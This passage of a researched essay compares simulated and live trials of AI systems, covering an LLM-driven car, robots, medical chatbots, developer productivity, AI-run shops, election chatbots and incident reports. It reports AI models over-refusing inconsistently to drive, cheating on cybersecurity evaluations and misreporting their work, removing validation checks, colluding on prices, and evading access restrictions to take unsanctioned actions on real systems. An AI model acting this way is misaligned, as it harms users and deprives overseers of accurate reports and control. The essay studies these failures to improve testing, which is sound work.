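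Some of the car's behaviour would be harder to anticipate. While the Corolla stood still, its control software built up a demand for acceleration, so the car overshot the requested speed when it set off. On Sol's third attempt, the command was for 1 metre per second, but the car reached 2.8. The researchers traced this to the Toyota-specific part of openpilot. A simulated car that simply obeyed its speed commands would not overshoot in this way.

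### Accurate diagnosis, unchanged driving

The models largely explained their failures accurately, but a correct explanation did not always improve their driving. Sol's stated plan for its third attempt was to ignore cone colours and keep the line of cones on its left. Sol then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the same point as before.

After its second attempt, Grok generated a plan to overlap its commands, with "short overlapping moves" on the third. Neither of its two follow-up commands on that attempt arrived before the previous one had expired. The plan was sound in general, but Grok responded so slowly, with a median of 17.7 seconds between commands, that only long moves could have overlapped.

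Astra did change its driving. In its reflection, it proposed speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends, and on the second attempt every command stayed within that range. It also requested camera images 33 times, up from 13. On its third attempt, Fable had the first line of cones on the correct side.

Other researchers had already found this gap between knowing and doing in language models playing games. It matters for testing because Sol and Grok would do well on a benchmark that asks a model to explain a failed drive. A closed-loop test is needed to see whether the explanation changes how the model drives, although a closed-loop simulation might be enough. It is also unclear how much Astra learned about driving in general, because it had seen the first half of the course by its second attempt and nobody tested it on another course.

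### Refusals to drive a real car

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that Astra often refused to drive, although Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra's refusals depended on how clearly the setup indicated that the car was real. In one version, the observation tool reported whether it was connected to a simulator or a physical vehicle, and Astra consistently refused, citing that report.

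Reassuring Astra made it refuse earlier. When the researchers explained that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake and that the car had completed more than ten supervised runs, Astra began refusing before it had called any tool. In 16 conversations with one version of the instructions, it never drove, and in 12 of them it refused before the operator gave the signal to start. In other conversations, it said it was ready and then refused when the signal came. The researchers eventually found a setup in which every model drove on every attempt.

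A refusal is a failure if the requirement is to complete the course. But a developer might reasonably want a model to decline to control a car it has never driven. Astra's caution was easy to justify, since the safety driver had to brake in ten of the eleven scored attempts.

Astra's inconsistency is harder to defend. Ramabadran and colleagues cite RoboHarm, another test from September 2026, in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Neither a blanket rule against moving real machines nor a careful judgement of danger would explain both results.

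The refusals mean that a good driving score in simulation may not predict what a model will do with a real car. Simulation can measure how well a model drives a car it knows is virtual, but not whether it would agree to drive on a street. A model could also mistake a real machine for a simulated one and drop its caution, which could be dangerous. Some models in the study began to drive when told that the task was a simulation, and continued until they concluded from the camera images that the car was real. Distinguishing a real car from a simulated one is close to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test.

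Yet at least some of the refusals did not require a real car, because Astra was responding to text. A tester could give the model the same report of a physical vehicle in a simulator and see whether it refuses, though the report would be false and the rendered images would have to be convincing. A refusal found this way would count as unsampled in earlier simulations. All the refusals occurred during development, so they do not appear in the progress scores, and someone who read only the results table would not know about them.

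### What the eleven attempts can support

Each model had only one independent trial, because its attempts shared a conversation. At 95% confidence, a single failed trial is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which model drives best. The evidence about how the attempts failed is stronger, because the researchers published each attempt's camera images, commands, stated reasons and measured movements.

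The study also tested each model together with its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and prompts, which can greatly affect performance. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate at controlling simulated robot arms fell from 47.0% to 32.4% when they removed a grid that helped it locate objects. In DrivingBench, Fable's long delays may come partly from Claude Code or from the servers that ran the model. Astra and Sol used the same version of Codex, so the choice of application is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

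Nobody drove a simulated copy of the course, so none of the ten failures meets the paired-test standard. This is the most important gap for comparing live and simulated tests. The study shows that general-purpose models fail in these ways on a real car, but a good simulator might have shown most of the same failures. Someone could build the copy from the published course map and recordings. Running it once with the clock paused while the model thinks and once with the clock running would show how many of the failures came from thinking time.

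### Robots with simulated counterparts

General-purpose models have controlled household robots in several other physical tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in *Butter-Bench* (2025), completed an average of 40% of the tasks with a real robot, compared with 95% for people. Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Astra completed all 60 runs of six simulated tabletop tasks and 24 of 25 runs of five physical tasks, such as folding a towel and opening a basket.

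The VIA results show that Astra can control a real machine reliably when it has time to think. Its scores on simulated and real tasks were similar, but this does not show that the simulator was accurate, because the tasks used different robots and objects. Long pauses matter less with a towel, which stays where it is, than with the Corolla, which kept rolling. Hu and colleagues say that slow responses make their method unsuitable for tasks such as catching a ball. They also found a problem specific to simulation, where the models might try to read the simulator's source files to locate the objects unless file access was blocked.

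*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested three systems on matched tasks in a real home and in a simulated copy of that home, with 30 runs per task in each setting. The systems were Astra, running in Codex, and two models trained on robot data. Scores measure partial progress, out of 100.

| System | Separate abilities, simulated | Separate abilities, real | Open-ended chores, simulated | Open-ended chores, real |
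|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

All three systems did slightly worse in the real home, but their overall order on the test of separate abilities stayed the same. Mao and colleagues call the rankings broadly consistent, although the two weaker systems swapped places on open-ended chores and on the object-handling part of the test. As in Rally Estonia, simulation predicted the large difference correctly but was less reliable for small ones. Its results for Astra were close to the correct finding that the model fails at most household chores.

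Simulation can also detect a weakness but underestimate it. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested robots with instructions that were shortened without changing the task, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". In simulation, success rates fell by an average of about 20% relative to the full instructions. In 270 trials with real robots, success fell from 77.78% to 45.93%, a relative drop of 41%. The real tasks were simpler than the simulated ones, so the two drops are not directly comparable. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

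*RESET* (2026) comes closest to a paired test. It uses a language model to improve robot programs in simulation, then runs the finished programs unchanged on real robots. For each real trial, the researchers worked out the objects' starting positions from the first camera image, recreated that layout in the simulator and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on one two-armed robot, and in 90% on a second.

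The second robot's match rate between real and simulated outcomes is lower but more impressive. The first robot succeeded in 91% of real trials and about 97% of simulated ones, so its outcomes would match about 89% of the time even if they were unrelated. The second robot succeeded in 76% of real trials and about 80% of simulated ones, so unrelated outcomes would match only about 66% of the time.

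The simulator missed at most 8 of the second robot's 19 real failures, because the simulated and real outcomes differed in 8 of the 80 trials. But the programs were already fixed when the robots moved, so thinking time could not cause a failure, and the researchers copied each simulated layout from a real trial that had already been run. The simulator was also much less accurate for a humanoid robot, which succeeded in 33% of real trials (13 of 40) but 84% of simulated trials on the same four tasks.

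## Live trials of AI systems that act through software and people

Most general-purpose models affect the world through software and the people who use them, rather than by controlling a car or a robot arm. They answer questions, write code and place orders. A trial of such a system can be live without being physical. The system acts in real time and with real effects, in a real setting made up of users, money, organisations and software.

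People and software are hard to simulate for reasons that do not apply to physical parts such as tyres. A customer may lie to get a discount, a patient may leave out the symptom that matters, and a company may replace the model behind its chatbot during a test.

Testers can mix real and artificial parts here, as they do with cars. Four trials show the range:

| Subject | Usual stand-in | What the trial made real | What stayed artificial |
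|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Exam questions, or a model playing the patient | Members of the public | The illnesses |
| Programming | Short tasks that software can check | Developers and their own projects | A ban on AI for half the tasks |
| Running a shop | A demand formula and AI-written emails | Customers and money | The wholesaler |
| Voting information | A fixed list of questions and answers | Current chatbots and election rules | The voters |

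Only the programming and shop trials had real effects. The medical trial was more like testing a car on a closed course, because the illnesses were invented and a wrong answer couldn't hurt anyone.

### Medical advice with and without a patient

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs, the language models behind chatbots, help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

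The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios to treat as their own symptoms. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran 300 conversations in which another model simulated the patient.

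| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient advised by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person advised by a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

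In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with real people, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Much of this drop came from what people typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. At most about half of the models' correct suggestions reached the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

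The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

MedQA, the usual benchmark, could not have produced these failures because it does not model how patients behave. It consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, so there is no patient who might forget a symptom or ignore good advice. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as their scenarios. A model's score on those questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using it, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

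The simulated patients revealed the problem better than the exam questions did. Accuracy in naming conditions dropped by 34 points with simulated patients, compared with at least 60 with real people, so a developer who had run the simulation would have known that conversation was a weak point. But the simulation did not show which scenarios would go wrong. Its scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the real ones, and its scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related. On that second task, the simulated patients were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people varied much more.

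A better benchmark could probably catch part of the failure. Testers could replay the messages that real people sent and check whether a new model finds the right condition despite the missing details. But this test is open-loop, so if the new model asks a question that the old one did not, the recording contains no answer. A benchmark would also miss failures if it gave full marks whenever the right condition appeared in the conversation. The score would be 69%, with no marks lost when the person did not take up the suggestion.

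The participants were not ill, which could have made the results better or worse than they would be in practice. Real patients know more about their symptoms than a written scenario can convey, but they may also be frightened. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap between benchmark scores and results with users.

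### Programmers on their own projects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with higher realism but far fewer people. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on time is

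S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | S |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a large time saving is very unlikely.

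Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56% on tasks that researchers invented. In one, developers built a basic web server to pass tests they could see. This task required no knowledge of an existing project, and similar code probably appears many times in a model's training data. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

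Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can complete a task alone, while the trial measured whether a person finishes sooner with its help, so the slowdown does not prove the benchmarks wrong. It contradicts only the expectation that AI would save these developers time. Benchmarks missed the slowdown partly because they rarely used large, mature projects, and partly because an automatic check that the code works does not measure the time a person spends correcting or tidying it. Harder benchmark tasks could fix the first problem, but the second can only be fixed by timing developers as they work.

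The choice of measure matters in field data as well. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers from MIT and the Wharton School. When developers used agents that edit code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would therefore find a much larger gain than one that counted releases.

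#### When people refuse the control condition

The 2025 result is now out of date, and METR's attempt to replace it ran into a problem that doesn't arise in trials with drivers or robots. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

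Both intervals include zero, and the true savings were probably larger than estimated. METR (2026) explains that some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

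Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving. Consistent with this, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a saving of 6% across all submitted tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

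Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had thought AI made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

One solution is to compare two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Everyone worked with AI and no one could withhold a task, but the researchers chose the task, so the pilot lost some of the realism that had made the first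 trial informative.

#### Agents working alone

As models need less supervision, testers can also compare benchmark results with work that agents do on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

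Agents are also improving at real work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

Agents' success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A benchmark made up of tasks with checkable answers may contain too little of the work at which agents still fail, and so miss those failures.

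In a more direct check, Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This method needs human judges but no control group, so developers' reluctance to work without AI does not affect it.

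### A shop in an office

The shop trials come closest to comparing a simulation with a live trial of the same job. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings.

A formula simulated the customers, who could change how much they bought but could not haggle, complain or lie. GPT-4o set a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity for each product, and the simulator adjusted sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer. For example, if a drink sells ten cans a day at its normal price and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 10% cuts expected sales to 8.5 cans.

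Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476.

Petersson and Backlund's company, Andon Labs, and Anthropic then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

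The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office joke. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers, so any item marked up by less than a third sold to them at a loss. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, directed customers' payments to a nonexistent account, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell online for $15.

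| Failure in the shop | Could Vending-Bench have produced it? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Giving discounts to persuasive customers | No, the customers could not speak | Unmodelled |
| Giving out an invented payment account | No, customers paid automatically | Unmodelled |
| Pricing goods below cost | Yes, though without customers asking for them | Probably unsampled |
| Losing touch with reality | Yes, and it did | Not missed |

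These classifications are tentative because the trial was not a paired test. The published simulation results cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not 3.7, and the simulated and live versions of the job used different tools. Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, because many tried to make Claudius misbehave.

#### A recovery that the simulation did not predict

The last row of the table includes a live result that was better than expected from the simulation. In Vending-Bench, every model had runs that went off course, and models rarely recovered from the worst ones. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated an order as delivered, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The simulator could not produce a reply from the FBI, and in Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, Petersson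 says that the model's messages grew more extreme when no answer came.

Claudius had a similar episode on 31 March and 1 April 2025. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team, described an April Fool's joke that nobody had played, and resumed running the shop.

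Anthropic does not know how the recovery happened, and a single episode with a different model is weak evidence. But people in a real setting can correct a system as well as mislead it. Bean and colleagues also saw some users steer a chatbot away from its mistakes. A simulation without such people may overestimate how long a failure will last.

#### Repairing the shop and the simulator

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, records of what each item had cost, and a rule to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. A second agent, added as a chief executive, reduced discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it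 refused it.

Employees kept finding new weaknesses. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered one employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and accepted an unsupported claim that another employee had been elected chief executive. Testers could add all of these cases to a benchmark now, but before the trial they would have had to think of them themselves.

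According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs drew on lessons from real deployments for Vending-Bench 2, which has dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Every run now includes difficulties that the original simulator could not represent.

The simulated business still pauses while the model responds. In the original version, each action moves the clock forward by a fixed amount, between five minutes and five hours, regardless of response time. Real customers can make requests while the model is handling earlier ones. When Fortune (2026) tried an AI shopkeeper from Andon Labs, dozens of simultaneous requests made it lose track of several orders and record items as bought when they were not. It also ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

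Higher simulator scores have not guaranteed a profitable business. Backlund says current models always survive Vending-Bench 2's simulated year. Yet AI Engineer (2026), a conference page on a talk by Petersson, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 before fixed costs in two months of running a café in Stockholm, having spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the orders, which included 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A vending simulator could not have revealed these mistakes because a vending machine has no kitchen.

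Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model, and the café's results improved modestly. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the new manager checked stock down to the box, but that most of the menu was unavailable. The swap may have replaced one ordering problem with another. With only one café and one change of model, nobody can separate the model's effect from the effects of the season or of staff having learned the job.

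Simulations can also reveal unexpected behavior. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, which US law forbids real competitors to do. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The benchmark's score is the money left at the end, so finding the misconduct required reading the emails.

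### Testing the product that people use

A trial can use real questions and models and still test the wrong system. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Asked about a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

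Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, which other companies' programs use to send text to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The consumer app and the API can use the same model with different harnesses, such as different instructions or search tools. DrivingBench and the robot tests also make it hard to separate a model from its harness.

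If Anthropic is right, some of the errors were false alarms, because a person using the app would not have seen them. Testing the model without the app's tools can also miss failures, such as an error caused by a misleading page that the search tool brings in.

The researchers say that they compared the two interfaces in a separate internal study and got similar results. That weakens Anthropic's objection, but outsiders would need to see both sets of answers to judge how similar they were. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes an earlier test of five models through their APIs. Participants rated more than half the answers inaccurate, and AP noted at the time that people do not normally use chatbots through APIs. Testers can avoid this dispute by sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates.

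A benchmark could have caught most of these errors, because election offices publish the correct deadlines. It would have to test the consumer product, and its answer key would need updating because rules and dates change between elections. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so October's error rate may no longer apply.

The web pages that chatbots draw on are harder to reproduce. Campaigns now write material for chatbots to find and repeat. When the researchers asked about attacks on candidates, the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources than for other questions. A benchmark that uses saved pages cannot include material that campaigns publish after the pages are saved.

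Testing a chatbot with a single question can miss failures that a short conversation reveals. NPR's reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their political views. All but Gemini supplied one within two or three prompts. A benchmark that stopped after the first answer would have recorded five refusals and missed the later recommendations. A tester could have found them by scripting a follow-up message, without involving voters.

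## Whether live trials can test AI systems whose settings cannot be simulated

Part of the case for testing general-purpose models in live trials is an analogy with driving. It has four premises:

1. Live trials of driving systems found failures that simulation had missed.
2. They found them because the real world supplied conditions that no tester had specified.
3. General-purpose models meet even more such conditions.
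4. A live trial can sample those conditions, make the failures visible and limit the harm.

Past driving trials have revealed some failures that simulation missed, most clearly the small electric car's perception failures on the real track. But none of the 14 competition failures met the paired-test standard, so nobody knows how often this happens.

Unforeseen conditions caused only some of the failures in the live trials. The invalid steering value at Thruxton was one such condition. But the small car failed because of sensor noise, and the models in DrivingBench failed partly because they responded slowly. Engineers already knew that sensors are noisy and that computation takes time, and they can add both to a simulator. Only failures with unforeseen causes are therefore a reason to prefer live trials over improving the simulators.

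### Replaying real conversations

General-purpose models meet more varied conditions than cars, but their developers also have recordings of many real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI reuses them. The researchers take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model used. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and later check the forecast by grading real conversations the same way.

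In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times. A set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it seven times. But the replays' forecasts of the exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replays and the software that ran the released model. With a perfect copy of the latter, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversations were similar enough to those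 the new model later had. This is a familiar reality gap, and it counts against the idea that live settings reveal failures mainly by supplying new conditions.

Replay is harder for agents because a tool's output depends on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model, when asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the first model lacked these aids.

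Developers can therefore simulate more settings than it first appears. The main exceptions are long exchanges in which people react to what the model does, and new uses that nobody has recorded yet. For example, a company that lets a model make payments for the first time has no old sessions to replay.

### A system with no stated domain

A driving system has an operational design domain, so testers can say which roads and weather a trial should cover. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and the same model may be used to answer a question about a rash, pay an invoice and steer a car. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses the term ecological validity for how closely a test setting approximates real use, but a general-purpose model has no single real use to approximate.

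The failure rate in a trial depends on the mix of tasks:

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of tasks of type i and pᵢ is the failure rate on that type. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of routine requests and 10% of unusual ones. In an office where 5% of requests are unusual, it fails about 1% of the time. In an office where 30% are unusual, it fails 3.4% of the time. Someone who knows both mixes can convert one figure into the other, unless the second office has a type of request that never came up in the first.

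Testers can avoid this problem by running a trial within one profession or organisation, as METR did with programmers. This gives the model a specific domain, but each result covers very little. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, even findings from the company's monitoring of its own staff may not hold elsewhere, because they reflect how its researchers work.

### Failures that nobody notices

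An office agent's failure can be harder to notice than a car crash, which everyone at the track sees. If the agent reports that it checked an invoice when it did not, the result looks like a success.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, looked for hidden failures of this kind in cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and all five cheated, by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not allow. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because some models wrote almost nothing about the cheating. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring software may have missed cases.

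Newer models may make this harder. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

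A live trial therefore needs judges who do not rely on the agent's account. They can compare its reports with bank records, sent emails and system logs. They also need to measure how many errors they miss, which they can do by planting errors in the files they check. If judges find 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of similar real ones, and should divide the error rate they observe by 0.8. This correction does not work for errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

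Judges should also be independent of the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems. Three bills before the US Congress would instead have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime.

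### Harm done by the trial itself

In DrivingBench, the safety driver could stop the car before it hit anything, but an AI agent can send an email or delete a file before a supervisor has read what it is doing. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it leaks information or causes damage may itself cause the leak or the damage.

The Indian Express reported that an evaluation OpenAI had meant to contain affected an outside company's real systems in July 2026. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that these actions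 caused no real-world harm.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, in effect applying a stopping rule. It also restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Some harms are too serious to risk in a live trial, such as a patient dying because an agent mishandled a hospital's drug order. Live trials are suitable when mistakes are small, reversible and quick to notice. Otherwise, developers have to search for failures in artificial settings. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave. These audits have found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress, and models that invented replacement records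 without telling the user.

#### Staged release as a test

Developers can limit harm by releasing a model to a few people first and widening access only if it behaves well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example in which the company let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public site. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones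 they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that real use can reveal failures that a developer's tests miss, and that developers can turn those failures into new tests. It is little help in estimating how common such failures are, because OpenAI does not give the number of sessions. Safeguards also hide information, as safety drivers do, because nobody sees what a blocked agent would have done next.

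Even a limited release can have effects that nobody can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already read it and later used the method it described.

#### Incident reports with a denominator

Once a model is in wide use, incident reports can reveal failures too rare to show up in a trial. These reports are much more useful if they also include the total amount of use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 16,000 and one in 228,000, and it would be higher if the review missed any.

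AISI's nine runs out of 43 are about one in five. The two reviews counted different things, and AISI had switched on internet access, while the models in Anthropic's review reached the internet through configuration mistakes. Each figure therefore applies to a particular setting, and neither is a general rate at which Anthropic's models exceed their limits. An incident report that omits the setting is almost as hard to interpret as one that omits the denominator.

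The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation should become the main means of control, ahead of pre-release testing. This is sensible for harms that build up slowly, but it offers less protection against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

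### Models that change before the trial ends

Williams and colleagues studied four models that OpenAI released in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of one every two months. A three-month trial of any of them could have finished after the next model came out. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down went out of date in much the same way.

Behaviour can also shift while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's release period than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions and changes in what people ask may explain part of this. A week-long trial may therefore give unrepresentative results.

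If testers save each live failure with the messages and files that led to it, they can rerun it on every later version of the AI system, as Waymo can rerun an encounter with a stopped school bus. These cases remain useful after an update, even though the failure rate from the old trial no longer applies. Developers can also keep an old version available to an organisation until its trial ends, though this takes some extra computing. Shortening trials to fit between updates doesn't solve the problem, because shorter trials miss more failures.

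### Whether a live setting hides the test

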